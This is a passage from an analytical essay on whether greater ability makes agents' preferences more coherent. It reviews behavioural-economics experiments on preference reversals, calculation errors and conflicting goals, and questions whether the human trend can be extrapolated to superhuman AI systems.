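The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats the conflict as one between a person's interests at different times, which arises because rewards gain value steeply as they get closer. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by 1 plus a tenth of the number of days she must wait. She would take £50 today over £60 in a week, since the £60 is worth only about £35 to her now. But if both payments are delayed by another 60 days, they are worth about £7.14 and £7.79, so she prefers to wait for the £60. Once those 60 days have passed, she will switch to the £50, even though she has calculated correctly both times.

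Conflict of this kind can still produce orderly behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) describes a person as a patient long-run self and an impulsive short-run self. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers utility for both. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under certain assumptions, the two selves together behave like one agent who maximizes utility minus the utility lost to self-control, so an observer could describe the person as a single maximizer.

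That agent may still violate some standard conditions of rationality. Fudenberg and Levine argue that self-control gets disproportionately harder as temptation grows, and show that this can make a choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose a dieter's long-run self gives a salad 10 points, a biscuit 7 and a cake 0. Their immediate pleasures are 0, 1 and 3, and self-control subtracts the square of the pleasure she gives up by not choosing the most tempting option. If only salad and biscuits are on offer, the salad is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the biscuit 7, so she chooses the salad. If cake is also on offer, the salad is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and the biscuit 7 − 4 = 3, so she chooses the biscuit. She makes no errors in either case, so better arithmetic would not change her choices.

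### Telling conflict from noise

The most direct way to tell Beth from Carol is to repeat the choices. Suppose each makes errors 20% of the time, and the friend offers every pair of holidays five times and records the option chosen more often. The recorded choice will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Beth's recorded choices will form a cycle in about 5% of cases and Carol's in about 84%, compared with 16% and 52% when they chose only once from each pair.

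The trembling hand is convenient for calculations, but by itself it describes people poorly. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who face the same choice twice reverse themselves about 25% of the time when the two options have similar average payoffs. If a constant tremble caused this, they would reverse easy choices just as often. But a 15% chance of £30 with a 10% chance of £10 is clearly better than a 10% chance of £30 with a 15% chance of £10, and in two experiments with choices of this kind, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time.

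Alternatively, preferences may fluctuate. A person might be slightly more cautious on one occasion than on another, but still prefer the clearly better lottery on both. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, argue that psychologists need both fluctuating preferences and response errors to explain people's choices. A model with only response errors predicts too many choices of clearly worse lotteries, while a model with only fluctuating preferences predicts none.

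Bhatia and Loomes also show that noise can look like systematic incoherence. They simulate someone whose preferences are, on average, those of an expected-utility maximizer who cares only about average winnings, and add both kinds of noise. This person's most frequent choices still show the certainty effect, so they appear to violate independence.

Stanovich and West found no link between ability and the certainty effect. If noise were the main cause of the effect, and more able people made less noisy choices, they would show less of the effect, which would support premise 2. So either noise is not the main cause, or ability does little to reduce the noise that produces the effect.

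Conflict is also hardest to detect when preferences fluctuate. Suppose Carol's motives take turns instead of voting, with one motive determining her choices on all three pairs in each round. Her choices in any one round then fit a ranking, so they never form a cycle. Over many rounds, she chooses camping over the hotel two times out of three, and she makes the other two choices in her old cycle equally often. Someone who looked only at how often she changed her mind would mistake her for a person with one ranking and a lot of noise.

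Motives do seem to take turns. In *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012), how hard self-control is depends on how much of it a person has used recently, so she might resist a temptation at noon and give in to the same one at six. Fudenberg and Levine's earlier paper describes models by other economists in which the long-run self is only sometimes in control.

An experimenter can help distinguish random error from conflicting motives by checking whether lapses occur on the same days. For example, a man might choose cake over fruit on 20% of days and the lift over the stairs on 20% of days. If these are independent slips, he will do both on about 4% of days. If both come from a wish for comfort that prevails one day in five, he will do both on 20% of days. Researchers can look for several preference orderings within a language model in a similar way.

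Clustered lapses suggest conflicting motives but don't prove them. Sanborn and colleagues report that noise in people's judgements is correlated over time, and a tired man might make more slips of every kind. But tiredness should also lead him to pick things that no motive favours, such as a smaller slice of the same cake at a higher price. The most useful experiments therefore include some options that are worse than another in every way.

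### Reversals in autistic and non-autistic adults

*People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark, 2017) included such options. Participants saw pairs of products, each with one advantage over the other, such as a USB drive with more capacity and another that would last longer. A third product, the decoy, was slightly worse than one of the two in both respects. People rarely choose a decoy, but it tends to make them favour the product it resembles. Each of the ten pairs appeared twice, once with a decoy for each product. Participants who switched between the two products had reversed their preference, while those who chose the decoy had probably made a mistake.

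The 90 autistic adults chose more consistently than the 212 people in the comparison group, by about 0.6 standard deviations. They also chose fewer decoys, but controlling for this barely changed the difference in reversals. They took longer to choose, but this didn't explain the difference. Better memory for their earlier answers didn't explain it either, because decoys influenced them less even when they saw a pair for the first time. Farmer and colleagues suggest that autistic people judge each product more on its own and less by comparing it with the products around it.

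The groups were recruited from different places, a university's research database and a market-research panel, so they may have differed in other ways. A second study avoided this problem by comparing 370 people from one online platform who had very high or very low scores for autistic traits. It found a similar but weaker difference. So people plausibly differ in consistency for reasons other than how often they make random errors. The analyses also controlled for cognitive ability, so differences in ability plausibly aren't the whole explanation either.

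The same data come close to directly testing premise 2. In the first study, each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability halved the odds that a person chose a decoy, but raised the odds of choosing consistently rather than reversing by only about 10%, which was not statistically significant. In the second study, ability cut the odds of choosing a decoy by about a third and raised the odds of consistency by 16%, which narrowly missed significance.

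A rough average of the two studies gives a 13% gain in consistency, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 26%. So ability probably reduces reversals a little, but its effect on slips is several times larger. This is some evidence against premise 2, although being swayed by a decoy is not quite the same as having conflicting motives.

### Whether ability settles conflicts

Someone who accepts premise 2 could reply that clever people notice when their motives conflict and try to resolve the conflict. After an evening of cycling through the same options, Carol might decide that rest matters most this year and book the hotel.

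People do take steps against their own motives. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. An ordinary savings account seemed better in every way, but savers joined the clubs because doing so helped them control their spending. This shows that people can recognize a conflict between their motives and act on it, but not that abler people do so more often.

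Experiments on mental load give the reply more support. Fudenberg and Levine (2006) discuss two studies in which people found temptation harder to resist when another task occupied their minds. Load temporarily reduces a person's available mental capacity, so these experiments are better evidence about causes than a comparison between more and less able people. More capacity might help the planner if having less helps the doer. But Sanborn and colleagues note that load also makes people's choices more unpredictable, so some of the extra lapses could be random errors. The experiments also only reduce people's usual capacity, so they don't show what would happen if someone had much more than usual.

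A person who notices a conflict between motives may also not know which should win. Shefrin and Thaler ask what the man who wants fish at three o'clock should buy if he knows he will want meat by dinner. Buying the fish makes sense only if he regards his earlier preference as the right one. The woman who over-orders in restaurants has already decided which motive should win, so she can use her intelligence to plan around her appetite. The man hasn't, and even if he understood his situation perfectly, he might have no reason to prefer one dinner to the other. Experiments that let people revise their inconsistent choices can show how often they make such a decision.

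## Mistakes in calculation and inconsistency in goals

A person makes a calculation error when they have a goal but fail to work out which option serves it best. The man who wants fish at three o'clock and meat by dinner has a different problem, because he has no settled ranking of the two meals to calculate with. Premise 3 is that ability reduces both kinds of incoherence, but ability might reduce only calculation errors.

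Calculation errors need not be random, and incoherent goals can produce either erratic or highly predictable behaviour. All four combinations occur.

| | Varies from one occasion to the next | Happens the same way every time |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculation error** | A shopper adds up her bill wrongly | A patient ignores how rare a disease is |
| **Goal incoherence** | A woman's choice of job depends on her mood | A man resolves every night to go running and stays in bed every morning |

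The shopper wants the cheaper basket and would probably get the sum right if she did it again. The patient's mistake is more persistent. Suppose her disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy will test positive, so a positive result means only about a 2% chance of illness. If the patient neglects the 1-in-1,000 base rate, she will think the chance is about 95% each time she works it out. Yet her goal is to stay healthy, as a statistician's would be.

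The woman has one job offer abroad and another near her parents. On cheerful days she prefers to go, and on gloomy days she prefers to stay. Her mood today won't affect how either job turns out, and she wouldn't find out which she prefers by learning more about the jobs. The man's preferences change on a schedule. At night he prefers running to sleep, but at six in the morning he prefers sleep. He may also be making a calculation error, if he believes each night that he will get up. Correcting that error would stop him setting the alarm, but it wouldn't settle whether he should run.

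Repeating a choice can help show whether a departure is random, but not whether it comes from the calculation or the goal. The patient gives the same answer every time, so she would appear perfectly coherent on a test that only counts reversals. In the budget test, an arithmetic mistake and a change of mood can lower the efficiency index in the same way. The correlation between ability and coherence could therefore come entirely from calculation errors.

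### Showing people the rule they broke

If someone has a clear ranking but fails to act on it, she should want to correct her choice once she sees the failure. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw a series of rules, in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. If someone picks A over B and B over C, for example, the transitivity rule picks A over C for them. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then answered 33 lottery questions that the economists had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw every case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the contradiction alone.

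On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. When they saw that they had broken one, they changed their choices to fit it 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and left the contradiction as it was 37% of the time.

People might also change their choices because they think a rule on a screen must be right. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as one that gives C to anyone who picks A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants selected each reversed rule. The table shows how often people who selected a rule and broke it later changed their choices to fit it.

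| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency: whoever picks A over B does so again next time | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two gambles share does not change the choice between them | 55% | 25% |
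| Independence | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance: whoever sees a gamble with better chances throughout picks it | 29% | 44% |

The first two rows seem to show calculation errors that people were glad to fix, and the last two do not. Some figures in the right-hand column are rough because few people selected the reversed rules. For example, the 43% for consistency is three cases out of seven.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They concluded that people treat violations as mistakes only when the rule is irrelevant alternatives or transitivity. They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online and found a weaker version of the same effect. For the other rules, they suggest that people may not recognize a violation even when someone points it out. This seems plausible for the rules that involve mixing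 gambles. Seven cases are too few to show much about consistency.

The results for dominance support their suggestion. Someone who wants more money has no reason to pick a gamble with worse chances throughout, so a violation of dominance is about as clear a calculation error as an experiment can produce. Yet participants left 49% of these violations in place. Leaving a contradiction in place is therefore poor evidence that someone's goals conflict, since the person may have been tired or may not have understood the explanation. In a version of the experiment where choosing without the rule cost $1, people left 33% of contradictions in place at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last.

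A correction is ambiguous too, because a participant who had no ranking beforehand might adopt one that fits the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants reported that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and changed them all to follow it. This participant seems to have used the rule to settle an open question more than to correct a slip.

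A follow-up experiment could distinguish mistakes in calculation from inconsistency in goals. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can restore transitivity by reversing any one of the three choices. The experimenter could ask her which one she would reverse, then ask again a month later. If she had a ranking all along, she should know which choice was the mistake and give the same answer both times, but if she had no ranking, she might well give a different one.

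### Removing the risk

Another test doesn't require teaching people any rules. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, the participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at less is a mistake because it involves no risk.

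People usually overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and do the opposite with losses. Many economists explain this by saying that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, which would also produce the certainty effect and so violate independence. In Oprea's main experiment, with 184 people online, the pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). The pattern was stronger among people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

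Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea suspects that people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. This is still a calculation error in the sense used here, because a participant valuing a mirror wants as much money as possible but fails to work out how much she will get.

If Oprea is right, his result supports the forecast about machines but not premise 3. More capable people would come closer to maximizing expected utility because they guess less, but their goals would have been consistent from the start.

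The main criticism is that many participants didn't understand the experiment. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the data and found that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. Of all participants, 21% valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

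The critics also point out that careless answers alone can produce the pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50. That is far too much for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. If some people answer carelessly throughout, they show the pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, which produces a correlation between the two.

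Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach participants the payment rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and by the last question the error rate for mirrors had fallen by more than half. He also reports that participants who made no errors still misvalued mirrors in the usual direction on average, and that the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong among them as in the whole sample.

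Both sides can be right about the people who made no errors, because a minority with large mistakes can shift an average without moving the median. The median matters more for premise 3. If a typical person who understands the task can value a guaranteed $22.50 correctly and still values the lottery differently, she probably isn't just miscalculating.

A larger set of experiments mostly supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had 666 people fill in a table of the chances and prizes before each choice, to check that they understood it. To test for the certainty effect, they offered people a sure payment or a gamble, and then the same pair with every chance of winning divided by five. When people filled in the tables correctly, they chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often after the division, compared with only 8 points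 when they made errors. So people violated independence more when they understood the options. In versions without risk, the effect shrank sharply once the economists excluded confused participants or made the absence of risk more obvious.

Bernheim and colleagues found that even people who filled in the tables correctly often chose the smaller of two certain payments, so some of the 15 points could still come from calculation errors.

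The certainty effect isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistent goals either. Someone who gives extra weight to certainty can still rank gambles consistently, like the cautious person who judges them by their worst prize. Greater ability would help someone like this follow their ranking more exactly, so they would violate independence more reliably.

### Whether abler people set the standard

When people depart from a textbook rule of reasoning, either they or the textbook could be wrong. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary reasoners in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a speaker knows, and performance, what she says when tired or distracted. He argued that rules of reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions, so experiments cannot show that people's underlying competence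 is faulty. In his view, experiments can reveal only lapses in performance, gaps in education, or researchers' use of the wrong rule.

Stanovich and West brought ability into this debate in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). Students who followed the textbook rule on one task tended to follow it on others, which would not be expected if mistakes were only momentary lapses. On many tasks, these students also had higher college-entrance scores. Stanovich and West took this as support for the textbook rules, because people who understand a problem better should be more likely to get it right. On some base-rate problems, students with higher scores were no more likely to give the textbook answer. In those cases, Stanovich and West were more inclined to suspect a problem with the rule or with how students had read the question.

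The evidence against lapses is weaker than it looks, because a careless student will make mistakes on many tasks. But it is reasonable to think that better understanding tends to produce better answers, and this is part of the reason for letting language models reason before they choose.

The idea is harder to apply to goals. If people with high test scores preferred chess to football, nobody would conclude that football fans were mistaken. Bernheim and colleagues make a related point about sugary drinks. A researcher can show that someone who drinks too many has false beliefs about the health risks. But if the drinker knows all the risks and thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact will prove that she has the wrong objective.

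Transitivity is an intermediate case, because it requires only that people's preferences be consistent, whatever those preferences are. If more able people accept it more readily, that is some evidence that it is a good rule. But people can accept a rule without following it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke rules 30% of the time when they had selected them and 24% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Likewise, the man who resolves to go running every night may agree that he ought to make up his mind and still not do it.

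The evidence on independence points slightly the other way. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment on this rule with 500 people online, who also answered ten reflection questions. When people with below-average scores saw that they had broken the rule, they changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. By Stanovich and West's reasoning, this counts against independence, because people with higher scores were less inclined to defer to it.

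This is weak evidence, though, because across the whole sample, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases and to fit its reverse in 31% of cases. With revisions that noisy, it is unclear how many participants understood what they were revising. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that greater ability leads people to accept independence, the rule that separates expected-utility maximizers from other consistent choosers.

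### Whether an agent can reason its way to one set of goals

The main argument against premise 3 goes back at least to David Hume, who held that we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but our wants don't come from reason. Suppose a museum director wants visitors to see her paintings and also wants to protect them from light. If she knew more about pigments, she could work out exactly how much damage each extra hour of opening does, but not how many visits would justify losing a year of a painting's life. If she has no view on that, she has no single ranking of opening hours.

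A defender of premise 3 can reply that a clever director would notice the problem and have a reason to fix it. Suppose she opens the east gallery for an extra hour a day, which brings in 1,000 visits and takes a year off a painting's life. She refuses to do the same in the west gallery, where the extra hour would do equal damage but bring in 5,000 visits. If she moved the hour from east to west, she would gain 4,000 visits with no extra damage. If she makes every swap of this kind, she will end up trading visits for damage at one rate throughout the museum, as if she had a single ranking. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about a hospital budget in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

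In this case premise 3 looks right. The director's two existing goals give her enough reason to make the swap, without a separate desire to be consistent, and a more able director would be more likely to spot it. But the swaps don't determine what the rate should be. She could settle on 1,000 visits for a year of a painting's life or on 5,000, and she could change the rate next spring.

Some conflicts also can't be settled by a swap. The man in the earlier example loses an hour in bed every time he goes for a morning run. At night he would like an alarm clock that he can't switch off, but at six in the morning he would like to switch it off. Greater ability would help him both build the clock and disable it. He might do better with a compromise, such as running only on Saturdays, but he would still have to keep to it when he woke up on Saturday.

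In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a more ambitious way of unifying goals, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone might start out believing separately that lying, stealing and breaking promises are wrong. She might then decide that all three are wrong because they make people worse off, and become a utilitarian. Ngo compares this to scientists replacing a collection of observations with a general theory.

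The comparison is imperfect because a scientist can test a theory by its predictions, while a person who replaces her values with a principle has no such test. Any reason to do it must come from something she already wants, such as being able to justify herself to other people or avoiding arbitrary exceptions. But her other values can give her reasons to refuse. If she cares about keeping promises for its own sake, she can foresee that she would break some of them as a utilitarian, and the cleverer she is, the more clearly she will foresee this.

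Alternatively, an agent might unify its goals without having a reason to. If it learns by compressing what it knows, it could compress its values as a side effect. Whether an agent unifies its goals would then depend on how it learns, and one that learns differently could be just as able without doing so.

Many people seem to want their choices to be consistent, since most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants were willing to let the rules determine their choices. It is less clear that ability strengthens this wish. In the online experiment, the correlation between reflection scores and selecting independence was only 0.09, and the relation was not significant once the economists controlled for participants' understanding of the instructions. That experiment did not test transitivity, which the laboratory participants were much more willing to obey.

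## Extending the pattern beyond the human range

Suppose the first three premises hold, so that more able people have more consistent goals and also make fewer mistakes in acting on them. Premise 4 extends this pattern beyond the most able people. This requires a scale of ability that continues past them and some reason to expect the pattern to continue along it.

### What ten standard deviations would mean

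Designers of IQ tests fit people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people. If scores followed the curve exactly, the highest scorer among 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 10²³ would score 250 or more, which is ten standard deviations above average, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. A score that high has no established meaning, because IQ scores rank people against each other and nobody would be expected to rank that high.

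According to Riot IQ, a test publisher, some experts think the scores only rank people, while others think they also measure amounts, so that equal gaps between scores stand for equal differences in ability. Even if the second view is right for people, nobody has checked it at levels that no person reaches.

The shape of the trend depends on the units used to measure ability. Suppose people make two fewer inconsistent choices for every ten extra puzzles they solve. If the last ten puzzles are much harder than the first ten, plotting the same results against difficulty gives a curve that flattens out. Both plots are correct, but they give different forecasts for someone who could solve far harder puzzles.

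Chess has a better scale, the Elo rating, which predicts the results of games. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about ten game points for every one her opponent scores. Because engines can play both people and each other, the scale continues past the best human. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives typical ratings of 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best person and 3700 for the best engines. Such an engine should score more than 99% of the game points against the human champion.

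Researchers have tried to build something similar for AI systems in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale that places both models and benchmarks. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, then added groups of people to the scale as if they were models. Average people scored 0.55 and experts in the relevant field scored 2.54, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

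To get this order, the Lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense and visual tests that are easy for people but have been hard for models. With those included, average people seemed more capable than the experts. One reason is that researchers had given average people mainly the easy tests and experts mainly the hard ones.

The Lab's follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four. By its main estimate, the best AI systems in late August 2026 were above every group of people on scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles, which are the closest of the four to the Raven's matrices in the human studies. In four of the ten runs of the statistical model, the best systems were below the average person on these puzzles. Whether a machine is beyond the human range therefore depends on the ability, and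 only some of these abilities are relevant to the human correlation.

### How wide the human range is

Extending a human trend to superhuman minds is a small extrapolation if people cover most of the range between a very weak mind and a superhuman one, but a large extrapolation if they cover very little of it.

Yudkowsky takes the second view in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He draws a scale of intelligence, placing a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two almost touching. He argues that all human brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, so Einstein's could differ from anyone else's only in small adjustments. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

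AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses machine performance to argue against Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow. If it were narrow, machines should cross it quickly, but in several games they took decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level. For Go, AI Impacts estimates more than 30 years.

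Other cases were much faster. AI Impacts found that image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, the best models passed average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025. That scale is based on technical benchmarks with clear answers, and most of the human groups had only two to four scores each.

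These times are a rough guide to the width of the human range. With more money and computing power, a field will make the same progress in fewer years, so the difference between chess and image classification may reflect spending as much as width.

The two sides also measure different things. Yudkowsky compares the designs of brains, while AI Impacts compares what people can do, and a small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. AI Impacts points out that runners' bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Which comparison matters for premise 4 depends on what makes people coherent. If coherence comes from the layout of the brain, which everyone shares, then human data contain almost no variation in the cause of coherence, even though people differ widely in skills such as chess.

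AI Impacts also doubts that anyone can infer much from differences between people. Each generation has new harmful mutations, and if some of these affect the brain, people will differ in ability no matter how hard it is to improve on the best of them. Similarly, removing a random part from a car will usually make it slower, but an engineer can't learn from this how to build a faster one.

This raises a problem for premise 4. Suppose that people with lower scores tend to have more of these small faults, and that the same faults make their choices erratic. The correlation between ability and coherence would then reflect the effect of having fewer faults. It would not extend beyond a person with no faults, who might be only a little more coherent than the most coherent people alive.

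### Correcting for a restricted range

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can explain the weak correlation among people. If people differ very little in ability, even a strong effect of ability on coherence would be hard to see.

Employers know this problem well. A company that hires only applicants with high test scores may find that the scores barely predict who does the job well, because everyone it hired scored about the same. Psychologists have a standard correction for this, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives under the name Thorndike Case 2. If *r* is the correlation in the narrow group and *u* is the ratio of the wider group's standard deviation to the narrow group's, the correlation in the wider group is

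r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

The formula follows from splitting the variation in coherence into two parts. With a correlation of *r* = 0.2, ability accounts for 4% of the variation and everything else for 96%. If the spread of ability triples (*u* = 3), the part due to ability grows ninefold, from 4 units to 36, while the rest stays at 96. Ability then accounts for 36 units out of 132, or about 27%. The correlation therefore rises from a weak 0.2 to a fairly strong 0.52, the square root of 0.27. With *u* = 10, it rises to 0.90.

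The calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line, so each step in ability adds the same amount of coherence throughout the wider range, and that people scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere. Le and Schmidt (2006) add that the formula suits cases where selection depended only on the test score. Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, shows that the formula can also hold for some curved relations with uneven scatter. But researchers would presumably need data from the wider range to find out whether the relation between ability and coherence is one of these.

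Within the human population, the correction is reasonable for studies of students, such as Dohmen and Gerasimou's. If the public's spread of ability is one and a half times as wide as the students', the study's correlation of 0.12 would become about 0.18.

Applied beyond the human population, the correction for range restriction assumes what premise 4 is meant to establish. An employer can look up the scores of the applicants she rejected, but there is no list of minds from which humans were selected. The value of *u* is therefore a guess, and a large enough guess will bring any positive correlation close to 1. The corrected correlation of 0.90 comes almost entirely from assuming that the same linear relationship continues beyond the human range.

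A straight-line decline in inconsistency can't continue for long. Suppose an average person makes 20% of her choices inconsistently, and this rate falls by 6 percentage points with each standard deviation of ability. It would reach zero at 3.3 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 2,300 exceeds. The rate can't go below zero, so the line has to bend, and predictions about a much abler agent depend on how it bends.

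### Two curves that agree among people

Here are two possibilities, with invented numbers. Let *z* be ability in standard deviations above the human average, on some scale that does continue past people. On the first theory, the rate of inconsistent choices is

0.20 · exp(−0.3z),

so each standard deviation removes about a quarter of whatever inconsistency is left. On the second theory, it is

0.08 + 0.12 · exp(−0.5z).

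Now 12 of the average person's 20 percentage points shrink faster, by about two fifths with each standard deviation, while the other 8 stay constant. At *z* = 0, both curves give 20% and fall at a rate of 6 percentage points per standard deviation.

| Ability (*z*) | No floor | Floor of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27.0% | 27.8% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 9.6% |
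| 8 | 1.8% | 8.2% |

The curves differ by at most one percentage point for the two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average. But at eight standard deviations, the second agent is inconsistent more than four times as often as the first.

The curves would be hard to tell apart in experiments on people. In a sample of 1,000, only about 23 people would be more than two standard deviations above average. If each made 25 choices, chance alone would typically move the group's average rate by more than a percentage point, and the curves differ by only about two points at that level. The gap is wider among people of very low ability, where the curves give 36% and 41% for someone two standard deviations below average. But these people are also the most likely to misread the instructions, which would raise their rate whichever theory is right.

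Changing the units of ability would stretch or squeeze both curves, but the second would still level off at 8%. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether some incoherence remains however high ability gets than to ask how steep the trend is.

Conflicting motives like Carol's could produce such a floor, because she would go on choosing in circles even if she never made a slip.

A floor could also exist because some inconsistency is useful. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues model a decision-maker whose brain adds noise while weighing the options. They show that, under this noise, a method of choosing that violates transitivity can be more accurate and earn more than one that respects it. A person might keep such a method however able she became, as long as her brain stayed noisy. A machine with less internal noise would gain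 less from it, so this kind of floor might not carry over to machines.

None of this makes the floor likely, since an agent might notice its remaining inconsistencies and remove them, as the exploitation argument predicts. But the human trend fits both curves about equally well, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would do this.

### Trends within a group and between groups

Even if a trend continued indefinitely among people, it might not apply to other kinds of mind. A relation that holds within each of two groups can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

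Suppose a supermarket chain gives its buyers a reasoning test and counts how many of each buyer's last 20 orders were inconsistent with the others. Three of the buyers are trainees who each buy for one shop, while three are senior buyers who each buy for 50 shops, whose managers all want different things.

| Buyer | Test score | Inconsistent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trainee 2 | 3 | 2 |
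| Trainee 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Senior buyer 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Senior buyer 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Senior buyer 3 | 8 | 5 |

Among both the trainees and the senior buyers, each extra point on the test goes with one fewer inconsistent order. But on average, the senior buyers score four points higher than the trainees and place four more inconsistent orders. Across all six buyers, the correlation between test scores and inconsistent orders is about +0.71. Someone who had seen only the trainees would expect a buyer who scored 7 to place no inconsistent orders.

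The trainees' data accurately show the effect of a higher score when the job stays the same, but the job changes. People and machines likewise differ in much besides ability, including their goals, how they acquired them and how many demands they face at once. These differences could make machines more or less consistent than the trend in people would predict. For instance, a machine never gets hungry, which might make it more consistent than a person of similar ability.

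### Whether simpler animals choose more coherently

The obvious groups to compare are humans and other species. In 2013, Stanovich argued that people are sometimes less rational than other animals because human minds are more complicated. According to Zilhão's account of the argument in *Cognition and Rationality*, people have plenty of brainpower to choose consistently, but the complexity of their minds makes the rules harder to follow.

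Part of the difficulty is that people respond to the context of a choice. Suppose a guest leaves the last slice of cake on the plate out of politeness, but takes a slice when there are two. Adding a second slice changes her choice between cake and no cake. An animal that ignores manners would eat a slice both times. People also choose actions for what they symbolize, such as voting in an election that one vote won't decide. And they have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't.

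If Stanovich is right, greater ability removes old sources of incoherence but also adds new ones. A superhuman mind that was more complicated than a human one might then be less coherent, even though more able people are more coherent than less able people.

His examples vary in strength. One comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a reward and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a 2007 experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, whereas people often reject low offers as unfair. But someone who prefers nothing to an insulting offer can still rank all the outcomes consistently, because she cares about something besides the reward. The guest is also coherent if taking the last slice counts as a different outcome from taking one of two. The smoker is a stronger example because describing his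 cigarettes differently doesn't resolve his struggle.

The argument also depends on simple animals being coherent, and many seem not to be. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested slime moulds, which are single cells with no brain. A slime mould spreads out in search of food and can "choose" a food by moving towards it. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved slime moulds chose the best food much more often after the researchers added a third food that was worse than the other two.

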